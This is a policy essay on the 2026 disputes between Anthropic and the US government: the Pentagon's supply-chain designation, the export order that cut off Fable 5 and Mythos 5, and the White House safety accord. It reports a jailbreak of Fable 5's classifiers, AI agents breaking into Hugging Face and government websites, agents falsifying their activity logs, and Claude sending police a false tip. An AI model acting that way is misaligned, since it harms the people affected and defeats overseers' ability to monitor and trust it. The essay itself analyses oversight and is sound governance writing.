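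The government's own documents did much to weaken its case for the designation. That case consisted entirely of a four-page memo by Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, who wrote it after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Two days later, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, the White House was discussing joint work on Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time. Officials who really believed the company might sabotage its software would probably not have pursued a deal or discussed joint work with it.

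The government's technical argument also changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a military operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic lacked the access to do so. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden changes, a risk similar to the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe. But the department tests each version and decides whether to install it, and it conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

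The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the argument about future versions. In April it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, weighing one company's finances against the military's need for AI during a war. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that good intentions make no difference. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority found that any failure to give notice did no harm because Anthropic later had a chance to respond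 and failed to change Hegseth's mind. It also found that the department acted because of the refused contract term, not Anthropic's support for regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she thought the word referred to deceptive acts and could not cover a restriction that a supplier states openly. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

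Her warning is convincing because every AI developer shapes its models through training, so on the majority's reading all of them could qualify as risks. The secretary could then choose which to label, including the one that had said no. The majority can fairly reply that Congress wrote "any person" into the law and can change it if it gives the secretary too much power.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the judges to agree to a rehearing, because the court had overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases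 are a weak basis for a prediction. The request was still pending on 20 November, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain for now, but it can't make its contractors boycott Anthropic.

### Claude and the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. American forces could keep using Claude during the six-month phase-out. They relied on Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help identify and select targets and reportedly ran Claude at the time. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November 2026, reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

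One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Nobody has shown publicly that Claude helped select the school. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. That is consistent with the court record, according to which Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its models.

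Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision on each strike. If so, this use of Claude did not break Anthropic's rule against autonomous weapons, whatever caused the deaths at Minab. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people may have checked targets at the same time, so this does not show how long anyone spent on each one. Still, a person who approves a machine's suggestions in a hurry may add little judgement, and Anthropic's clause set no minimum. The clause prohibited a kind of weapon that Claude was not ready to control, but did not restrict this use, which was already part of the war.

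### Who should set the limits?

Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. If generals depended on many suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden missions, they would have to plan around rules that no elected body had approved. This objection holds even for people who agree with Anthropic's two limits, because a company that can forbid autonomous weapons could also forbid the defence of an ally its owners dislike. If its AI were far ahead of everyone else's, the government might have to give way. Joel Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) he objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Amodei accepted part of this, writing in February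 that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

Anthropic was refusing to sell something, as businesses often do. It knew better than its customer where the product was likely to fail, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. "All lawful uses" also lets the government decide, at least at first, what is lawful, and a court may never review a secret programme. If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, as Davidson and colleagues fear, suppliers may be among the few left who can refuse, and a government that can punish them for refusing has removed another check on its own power.

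These principles usually do not conflict, because the department can buy from someone else. Lin said repeatedly that it was free to do so, and Notice & Comment points out that it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement. The government has a strong case for changing suppliers but a weak one for threatening a supplier's trade with everyone else. The principles do conflict when no other company has an adequate model. A refusal is then most effective as a check, but it also comes closest to letting a private company set military policy. When there are several capable rivals, as in 2026, a refusal mainly affects who gets the contract.

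Anthropic's refusal did not change the department's policy, but it brought the disagreement into the open, as the resignations over Watergate had done, and led to a ruling that the government may not punish a contractor for arguing in public. Anthropic could hold out because most of its customers were outside the Pentagon and Lin suspended most of the penalties after four weeks. A start-up with the Pentagon as its main customer would probably have signed by the deadline, whatever its founders believed.

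Export law gave the government another way to put pressure on Anthropic, which the Commerce Department used in June.

### What a law could have settled

The department's clause allowed all lawful uses, so its limits depended on the law. If Congress had banned AI mass surveillance and weapons that kill without a human decision, that clause and Anthropic's would have meant nearly the same thing. Elected representatives would have set the limits, which would have addressed the government's main complaint. The limits would also have bound OpenAI and every other supplier, so the department could not have avoided them by changing vendors.

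Such a law would need definitions that the two sides never had to agree on. For weapons, it would have to specify whether approving a list of targets counts as a human decision, and how much time and information the person must have. The department has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, but a secretary can rewrite a directive. For surveillance, Congress would have to decide what agencies may do with data they already hold or can buy, not only what they may collect. Someone outside the department would also need access to secret systems to check its compliance, because Anthropic's experience shows that a supplier can't check it.

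Legislation would not have ended every disagreement, because Amodei's doubts about Claude's reliability were about a particular product. A company could still refuse to sell a model for a lawful task that the model performs badly. Congress could protect such refusals by limiting the 2018 law to suppliers that act deceptively, though Henderson thought the law was already limited in this way.

Congress had an opportunity to step in. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell several committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed no such measures, and the committees did not ask for more.

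## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, it was also deciding who could use a model it considered too dangerous to sell openly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took over that kind of decision, with an order that left nobody able to use the company's two newest models.

### Who could use Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. Because criminals could use such a model to break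 into almost any computer system, Anthropic gave it only to organisations that would use it for defence.

The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. The partners could use the model to search their own products for flaws before attackers had a comparable one, while a bank that wasn't on the list had no access. Outsiders who installed Linux were also protected by repairs to it, but they couldn't use the model to check software they had written themselves.

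Anthropic chose the partners, but the government soon wanted to influence the choice. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos in April. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that the National Security Agency was already among the roughly 50 organisations that had it. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies, the White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

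On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Prioritising such organisations is a sensible way to ration a scarce defence, but it favours those that are already large. Anthropic also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need such tools, so its 200 or so partners were at most about one in a thousand of those in need. In October it introduced three levels of access that security teams can apply for, and it still decides who qualifies.

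### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only trusted Glasswing partners could use it. A jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning a way around its safeguards, might therefore give the public abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for its partners.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon was a Glasswing partner as well as Anthropic's investor and supplier. After the findings reached the government, officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, one of them told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026).

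At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

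| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Glasswing partners that Anthropic had selected |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | American organisations on a list that Lutnick approved |
| 1 July | The public | The approved American organisations, with other partners still under discussion |

The 26 June list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Lutnick, a cabinet secretary, was now choosing who could use a restricted model, as Anthropic had done in April.

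On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the government about readmitting other Glasswing partners, some of them abroad. So the government still had influence over who could use Mythos 5 after the legal order ended.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes Amazon's technique as a minor jailbreak of this kind. A more serious jailbreak would unlock a particular harmful behaviour, and the most serious, a universal jailbreak, would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours.

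To support this, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

The government described a more serious threat. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak gave users a working "cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer security, perhaps within a few weeks. These reasons call for different remedies,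 because a better classifier could stop the jailbreak but would not fix weak security on government networks.

Based on the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular jailbreak. Chinese intelligence would gain little by tricking Fable 5 into doing what a Chinese model already does. But Anthropic's comparison shows only that Amazon's examples were fairly harmless. If researchers could get past the safeguards within days of release, officials could reasonably worry that somebody else would get further. At the end of June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

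Anthropic had also spent two months warning the public how dangerous this kind of model was. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. The warnings had helped justify Glasswing, in which Anthropic chose the users, but they also made it easier for the government to justify taking over that choice.

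Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more ordinary programming requests. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the original safeguards, even though its secretary had treated them as an emergency.

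### Is using a model an export?

Export law usually works through public rules. BIS, the agency behind the chip controls, publishes lists of products that need a licence for particular destinations. In urgent cases it can instead send an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The June 2026 letter was new in that it covered every foreigner in the world.

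Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation also lets officials require a licence when a product might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation offers some support for keeping Mythos 5 from Chinese spies, but it seems not to cover users such as a Canadian lawyer.

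Lutnick used the rule on "deemed exports" to reach foreigners inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled source code to a French engineer in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule applies only when the company releases technology or source code, and a customer who uses Claude probably receives neither. When a customer asks Claude to check some software, the weights stay on the server and only an answer comes back.

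BIS itself had long taken a similar view of cloud software. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use as outside export law as long as the provider handed over no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, presumably because members thought BIS did not already have it.

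Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the models' weights most clearly count as controlled technology under the law, because they are the technology itself. But users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might be needed to fix the jailbreak. Particular answers might also count as controlled technology if they contained what someone needs to build a tool for cyberattacks. That would be a reason to block those answers, but to ban every other use as well, such as correcting a student's essay, the government would have to show that the safeguards couldn't block the dangerous ones.

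Commerce could also argue that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the compiled version that a computer runs. Engineers can do that with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover compiled programs. The comparison is a good one, but a court might give it less weight if distillation has become routine, as American security agencies allege.

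Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, challenged the order in a Washington court on 23 June. It argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to rule on the challenge.

The order was far easier to enforce than to justify. Anthropic ran Fable 5 itself, so it could turn the model off everywhere after receiving one letter. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, but chips are physical and smugglers still get them across borders. The same letter would not have stopped people from using copies of an open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that American limits on exporting strong encryption failed in the 1990s for a similar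 reason, because people could publish and copy the software.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company could apply for licences through a BIS website, but case-by-case licences are of little use to a service that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

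So the real remedy was negotiation. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily in the first days after the order, and more than 80 cybersecurity specialists signed an open letter supporting the company within two days. A small developer would have had trouble getting that access or support. Legion and other customers had no part in the talks, although they had lost a product they were paying for.

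In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the U.S. House of Representatives, two from each party, also asked for an explanation and to see the evidence. They asked whether Lutnick had followed the steps they read the 2018 act as requiring before officials identify an emerging technology, including consulting other agencies and notifying the public.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none had to. He said that is-informed letters, unlike licences, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). That is the usual procedure for such letters, but a control on emerging technology may require more.

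The withdrawal gave Anthropic little protection against a repeat. In return for it, the company promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or he thinks Anthropic has broken its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

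### Users outside the United States

Allied governments were worried that the order made no exception for them. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to frontier models "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Axios reports that losing the models also weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

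The immediate damage was probably limited. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which was weaker but good enough for most work. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the new models into their work had to stop mid-task. An order against a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year would do far more harm, and nothing in the legal reasoning would prevent such an order.

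Competitors used the order to market their own models. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that anyone in any country could download and run. A Japanese laboratory, Sakana, advertised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls", Lawfare reports. Training a model takes much longer than a day, so the order can have changed only the timing and the marketing. Still, it gave foreign customers a practical reason to prefer a weaker model that they could keep using.

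Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, an ally, paid for its own system, Galileo, because no American promise could fully rule that out. A frontier model is harder to duplicate because, unlike a navigation system, it needs a costly replacement every few months to stay competitive.

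Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, but that may change. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to work out which of their staff are foreign nationals and which models those staff can access. If developers build reliable nationality checks, a future order could cut off everyone abroad without affecting American customers, and far fewer people with influence in Washington would have a reason to complain.

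### Voluntary rules and the threat behind them

Ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system under which developers could give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly rejected mandatory licensing. Kessler told the House in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the voluntary system.

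OpenAI had already limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It may have shared the officials' concerns, but it also had good reason to treat the request as an instruction, because Anthropic had refused a request two weeks earlier and lost its best products.

Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued in an essay that officials should have the power to block a model when outside assessors find unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. On 12 June the company repeated that it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". No such statute existed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that, without one, the government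 can do little except stretch export controls and similar laws to cover such cases.

In August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration how a company could see the case against its model, answer it with technical evidence and appeal. They also asked for standards for emergency action. Any law would need such standards, because officials could not wait for a hearing if a jailbreak really let people attack power grids. Congress could let officials issue an order within hours but have it expire unless they proved their case to an independent body within a week or so. In June, such a body could have tested Amazon's technique on Fable 5 and the weaker models, so the public would not have had to rely on Anthropic's account of the results.

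## The September 2026 White House commitments and the calls to slow down

On 29 September 2026, leaders of six American technology companies signed a page of safety promises at the White House, and President Trump signed it too. They committed to audits but not to slowing down, though several of them had publicly agreed earlier that month that the industry was improving AI too fast.

### What the companies promised

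The document is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that each company agreed to establish:

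1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and they should keep models from breaking into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment of the same controls.
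4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

Suppose an auditor finds that a company's AI agents can reach the internet during a test that should be isolated. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which tells managers to fix it. If the committee instead decides the risk is acceptable, the accord gives the auditor no one else to report to. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty.

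Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors, so the companies also choose their own. A company that disliked a strict auditor could hire a more lenient one. One auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

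Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, mentioned "consequences" but didn't specify them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people and promised to name an overseer within days. He also named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. That agency acts against businesses that deceive customers, so it might have had a case against a company that falsely claimed to have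 completed its audits.

The accord could still do some good. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step". Directors who have received a written warning cannot plead ignorance later, and people who sue the company may be able to obtain the report. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI employees had warned managers about poor monitoring of new models months before those models broke into Hugging Face. Managers told them that testing had to keep to the release schedule. According to Görgen, the employees identified Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, as the person responsible for daily security decisions. A team that could report directly to the board might have got the warning past him.

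Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch, but Microsoft did not sign the accord. Two weeks later its president, Brad Smith, called for "real and effective" standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

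### The companies' own standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been planning a joint organisation since July. Görgen reports that its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, and that it would decide how developers report incidents. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the laboratories would have to create it without the government.

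The companies' record on reporting gives little reason for confidence in this plan. In August OpenAI learned that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare portal in June. It told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and omitted the case from a list of incidents it published days later. Its agents had also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI missed those intrusions, which were found by researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory.

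*AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by late October all six signatories were working on versions of self-regulation. Some were also deciding how to share their wealth. Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, Musk promised every American child a share of SpaceX, and Altman suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. Only Altman's proposal might give the recipient a say over how the company builds AI. But the government would also profit from OpenAI's growth, much as it took a share of the chip sales it was supposed to restrict.

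The White House had not given up its own authority either. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and had interacted improperly with government websites. A White House group called the Super Intelligence Force then told AI companies that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm were "not optional". The accord was only morally binding, so it could not make this compulsory. But after the June order against Anthropic's models, companies had reason to take the warning seriously whatever its legal basis.

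### From the employees' letter to a proposed law

In an open letter on 28 July called *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. They wanted the tools to be ready before governments needed them.

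Amodei went further in September, when he wrote that the industry must improve frontier models more slowly. He promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, on the same terms as employees. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, records how his rivals responded. Altman agreed and promised the same access at OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work. Agreeing required little of them at this stage, because the only specific promise was to let evaluators in.

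In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and it would let the government block a risky training run. A company that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

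The wait is the most unusual of these powers, and it makes sense only if it applies to every company. Cotra argues that a lead of a few months could become a large gap in capability once AI does most of the research. A company that waited alone would therefore risk falling far behind. If every company had to wait, none would lose ground to a competitor that obeyed the rule, and outsiders would have time to examine the new model before it influenced its successor. However, an American law would not bind Chinese companies, and Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei sees the perceived need to stay ahead of China as a limit on how far democracies can slow down.

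### Objections from several sides

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The term describes regulation that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control, for example by imposing costs that only the largest firms can afford. Sacks had welcomed the September accord as a sign that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

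Sacks's concern about cost is reasonable. If compliance cost $50 million, it would add 5% to a $1 billion training run but 50% to a $100 million run. A law could avoid much of this problem by covering only the most capable models. It is harder to see why Anthropic would seek regulatory capture through a law that lets officials block its own training, unless it expected officials to treat its rivals more harshly. The planned Standards Authority fits his description better, because the largest companies would write the rules.

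Other critics think Anthropic is doing too little. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The complaint is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Within a week they counted over 1,000 signatures, including those of safety researchers and of accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. These signatories can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings even if they disagree about what it should do instead.

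Amodei's case for a common rule is also the companies' best defence against this charge. It explains why Anthropic might refuse to pause alone, but doesn't justify any company keeping secret who has the power to stop its models. OpenAI has answered that it already slows down when necessary. It halted the rollout of a new model the day before the White House meeting, and Altman said that pacing sometimes meant not training a model at all. Huang prefers to get the engineering right and let independent evaluators question it, much as auditors examine a company's accounts.

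Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability and regulation instead of promises. Courts may impose some of that liability. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's anti-hacking law, and argues that the agents' autonomy is no defence, according to Duball. A large award would give every developer a reason to monitor its agents, but only after someone had been harmed and had proved it.

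Other countries' governments had even less influence than the American public. Görgen objects that companies whose agents had broken into an Australian government system were deciding how to supervise themselves without any other country present. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, governments stated that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone, but that principle gives Australia no say over a training run in California. The United States and China agreed in September on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he saw little reason to cooperate further while America was ahead.

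### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

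The companies accepted the need for secrecy and kept control of the research. The NSA may have had good reasons for secrecy, since publishing a flaw in widely used encryption before anyone can repair it would help thieves and spies. But the agency also intercepts foreign communications, and unrepaired flaws can help it do that, even though its job includes protecting American communications. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

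There is also little to challenge in a request, whereas a court can review a formal order and a legislature can ask which law authorised it. The banks, hospitals and foreign governments that rely on encryption had no part in the discussion, and the public learned of it from a newspaper. OpenAI and Anthropic could decline the pause, but a smaller company that depended on government contracts might have found it much harder to refuse.

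### Who could stop a training run or a release?

*Who Can Say No?* separates the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues count someone as having control only if that person can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt the action while it still matters, and must answer for failing to act. They would accept a company's claim that somebody has this power only if the company gave a name, a date, a measurable number, and either evidence that the stop had been used or tested, or an admission that it had not.

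| Actor | Could it stop a training run? | Could it stop a release? | Authority in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's chief executive | Yes | Yes | Ordinary management power |
| The company's board | Yes, if it can make executives comply | Yes, on the same condition | Company law and the firm's own rules |
| An auditor under the September accord | No | No | Reports to a board committee |
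| The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit | No | No | Access by the company's consent |
| A cloud supplier | Possibly, by withdrawing chips | Possibly, by refusing to host the model | Contract |
| The US Commerce Department | No clear power | It cut off two released models in June | Export law, on a reading no court has confirmed |
| The government, under Amodei's proposals | Yes | Yes | None until Congress passes a law |

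Most of the people with clear authority work for the company or sit on its board. As far as Rosenbacke and colleagues can tell, no laboratory has described anyone outside it who can stop anything. OpenAI is a partial exception. Its foundation's safety committee can halt a release under commitments to two state attorneys general, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

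Amodei compared his evaluators to bank supervisors, who also work inside the institutions they watch. *Who Can Say No?* lists what the comparison leaves out: a bank cannot punish its supervisor by withholding pay, and the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. Evaluators who have only a desk and a staff pass can discover a danger, but they then have to persuade the people who created it to act.

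Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping more records of them. Their test is still useful because outsiders can check the answers. It also shows that the accord changed little, since the companies promised more checking but left the authority to stop with the same executives and directors.

### What an enforceable version would need

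The first need is enough public staff to finish a review before the company moves on. Suppose properly examining a new model took 4,000 person-days of skilled work. Sixty calendar days contain about 43 working days, so the review would need about 93 people, and twice as many if two companies finished models at the same time. The 4,000 figure is invented, but any fixed waiting period creates this problem. If the agency had too few people, it would have to approve models it had not properly examined or keep asking for more time. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already has some of the expertise. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest paying evaluators from a pooled fund, so that no laboratory pays its own evaluators.

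Reviewers would need access during training. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from their agents in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Some of the agents had also falsified their activity logs, so reviewers would need records that the agents could not alter. *Who Can Say No?* proposes publishing how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A growing gap would be a warning that companies were starting new models before anyone had dealt with the problems in the old ones.

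The law would then have to say what officials may stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three actions: starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set capability level, and letting autonomous agents work outside a closed test environment. An emergency order would expire quickly unless an independent body extended it, and the company could appeal. Officials would also have to record their reasons for not acting. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

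Companies could begin with a contract that took effect once enough of them had signed. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks supervised one another through a clearing house, and legislation later took over that role. But a laboratory told to stop years of work could leave the contract or move the work abroad, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think lasting oversight needs a law. Trump opposes such a law, and Congress has not agreed on one. The accord is a good example of the substitution objection, since a moral promise replaced an agency that could enforce it. The objection doesn't apply to Amodei's November proposal, because he combined his warning with a request for legal powers.

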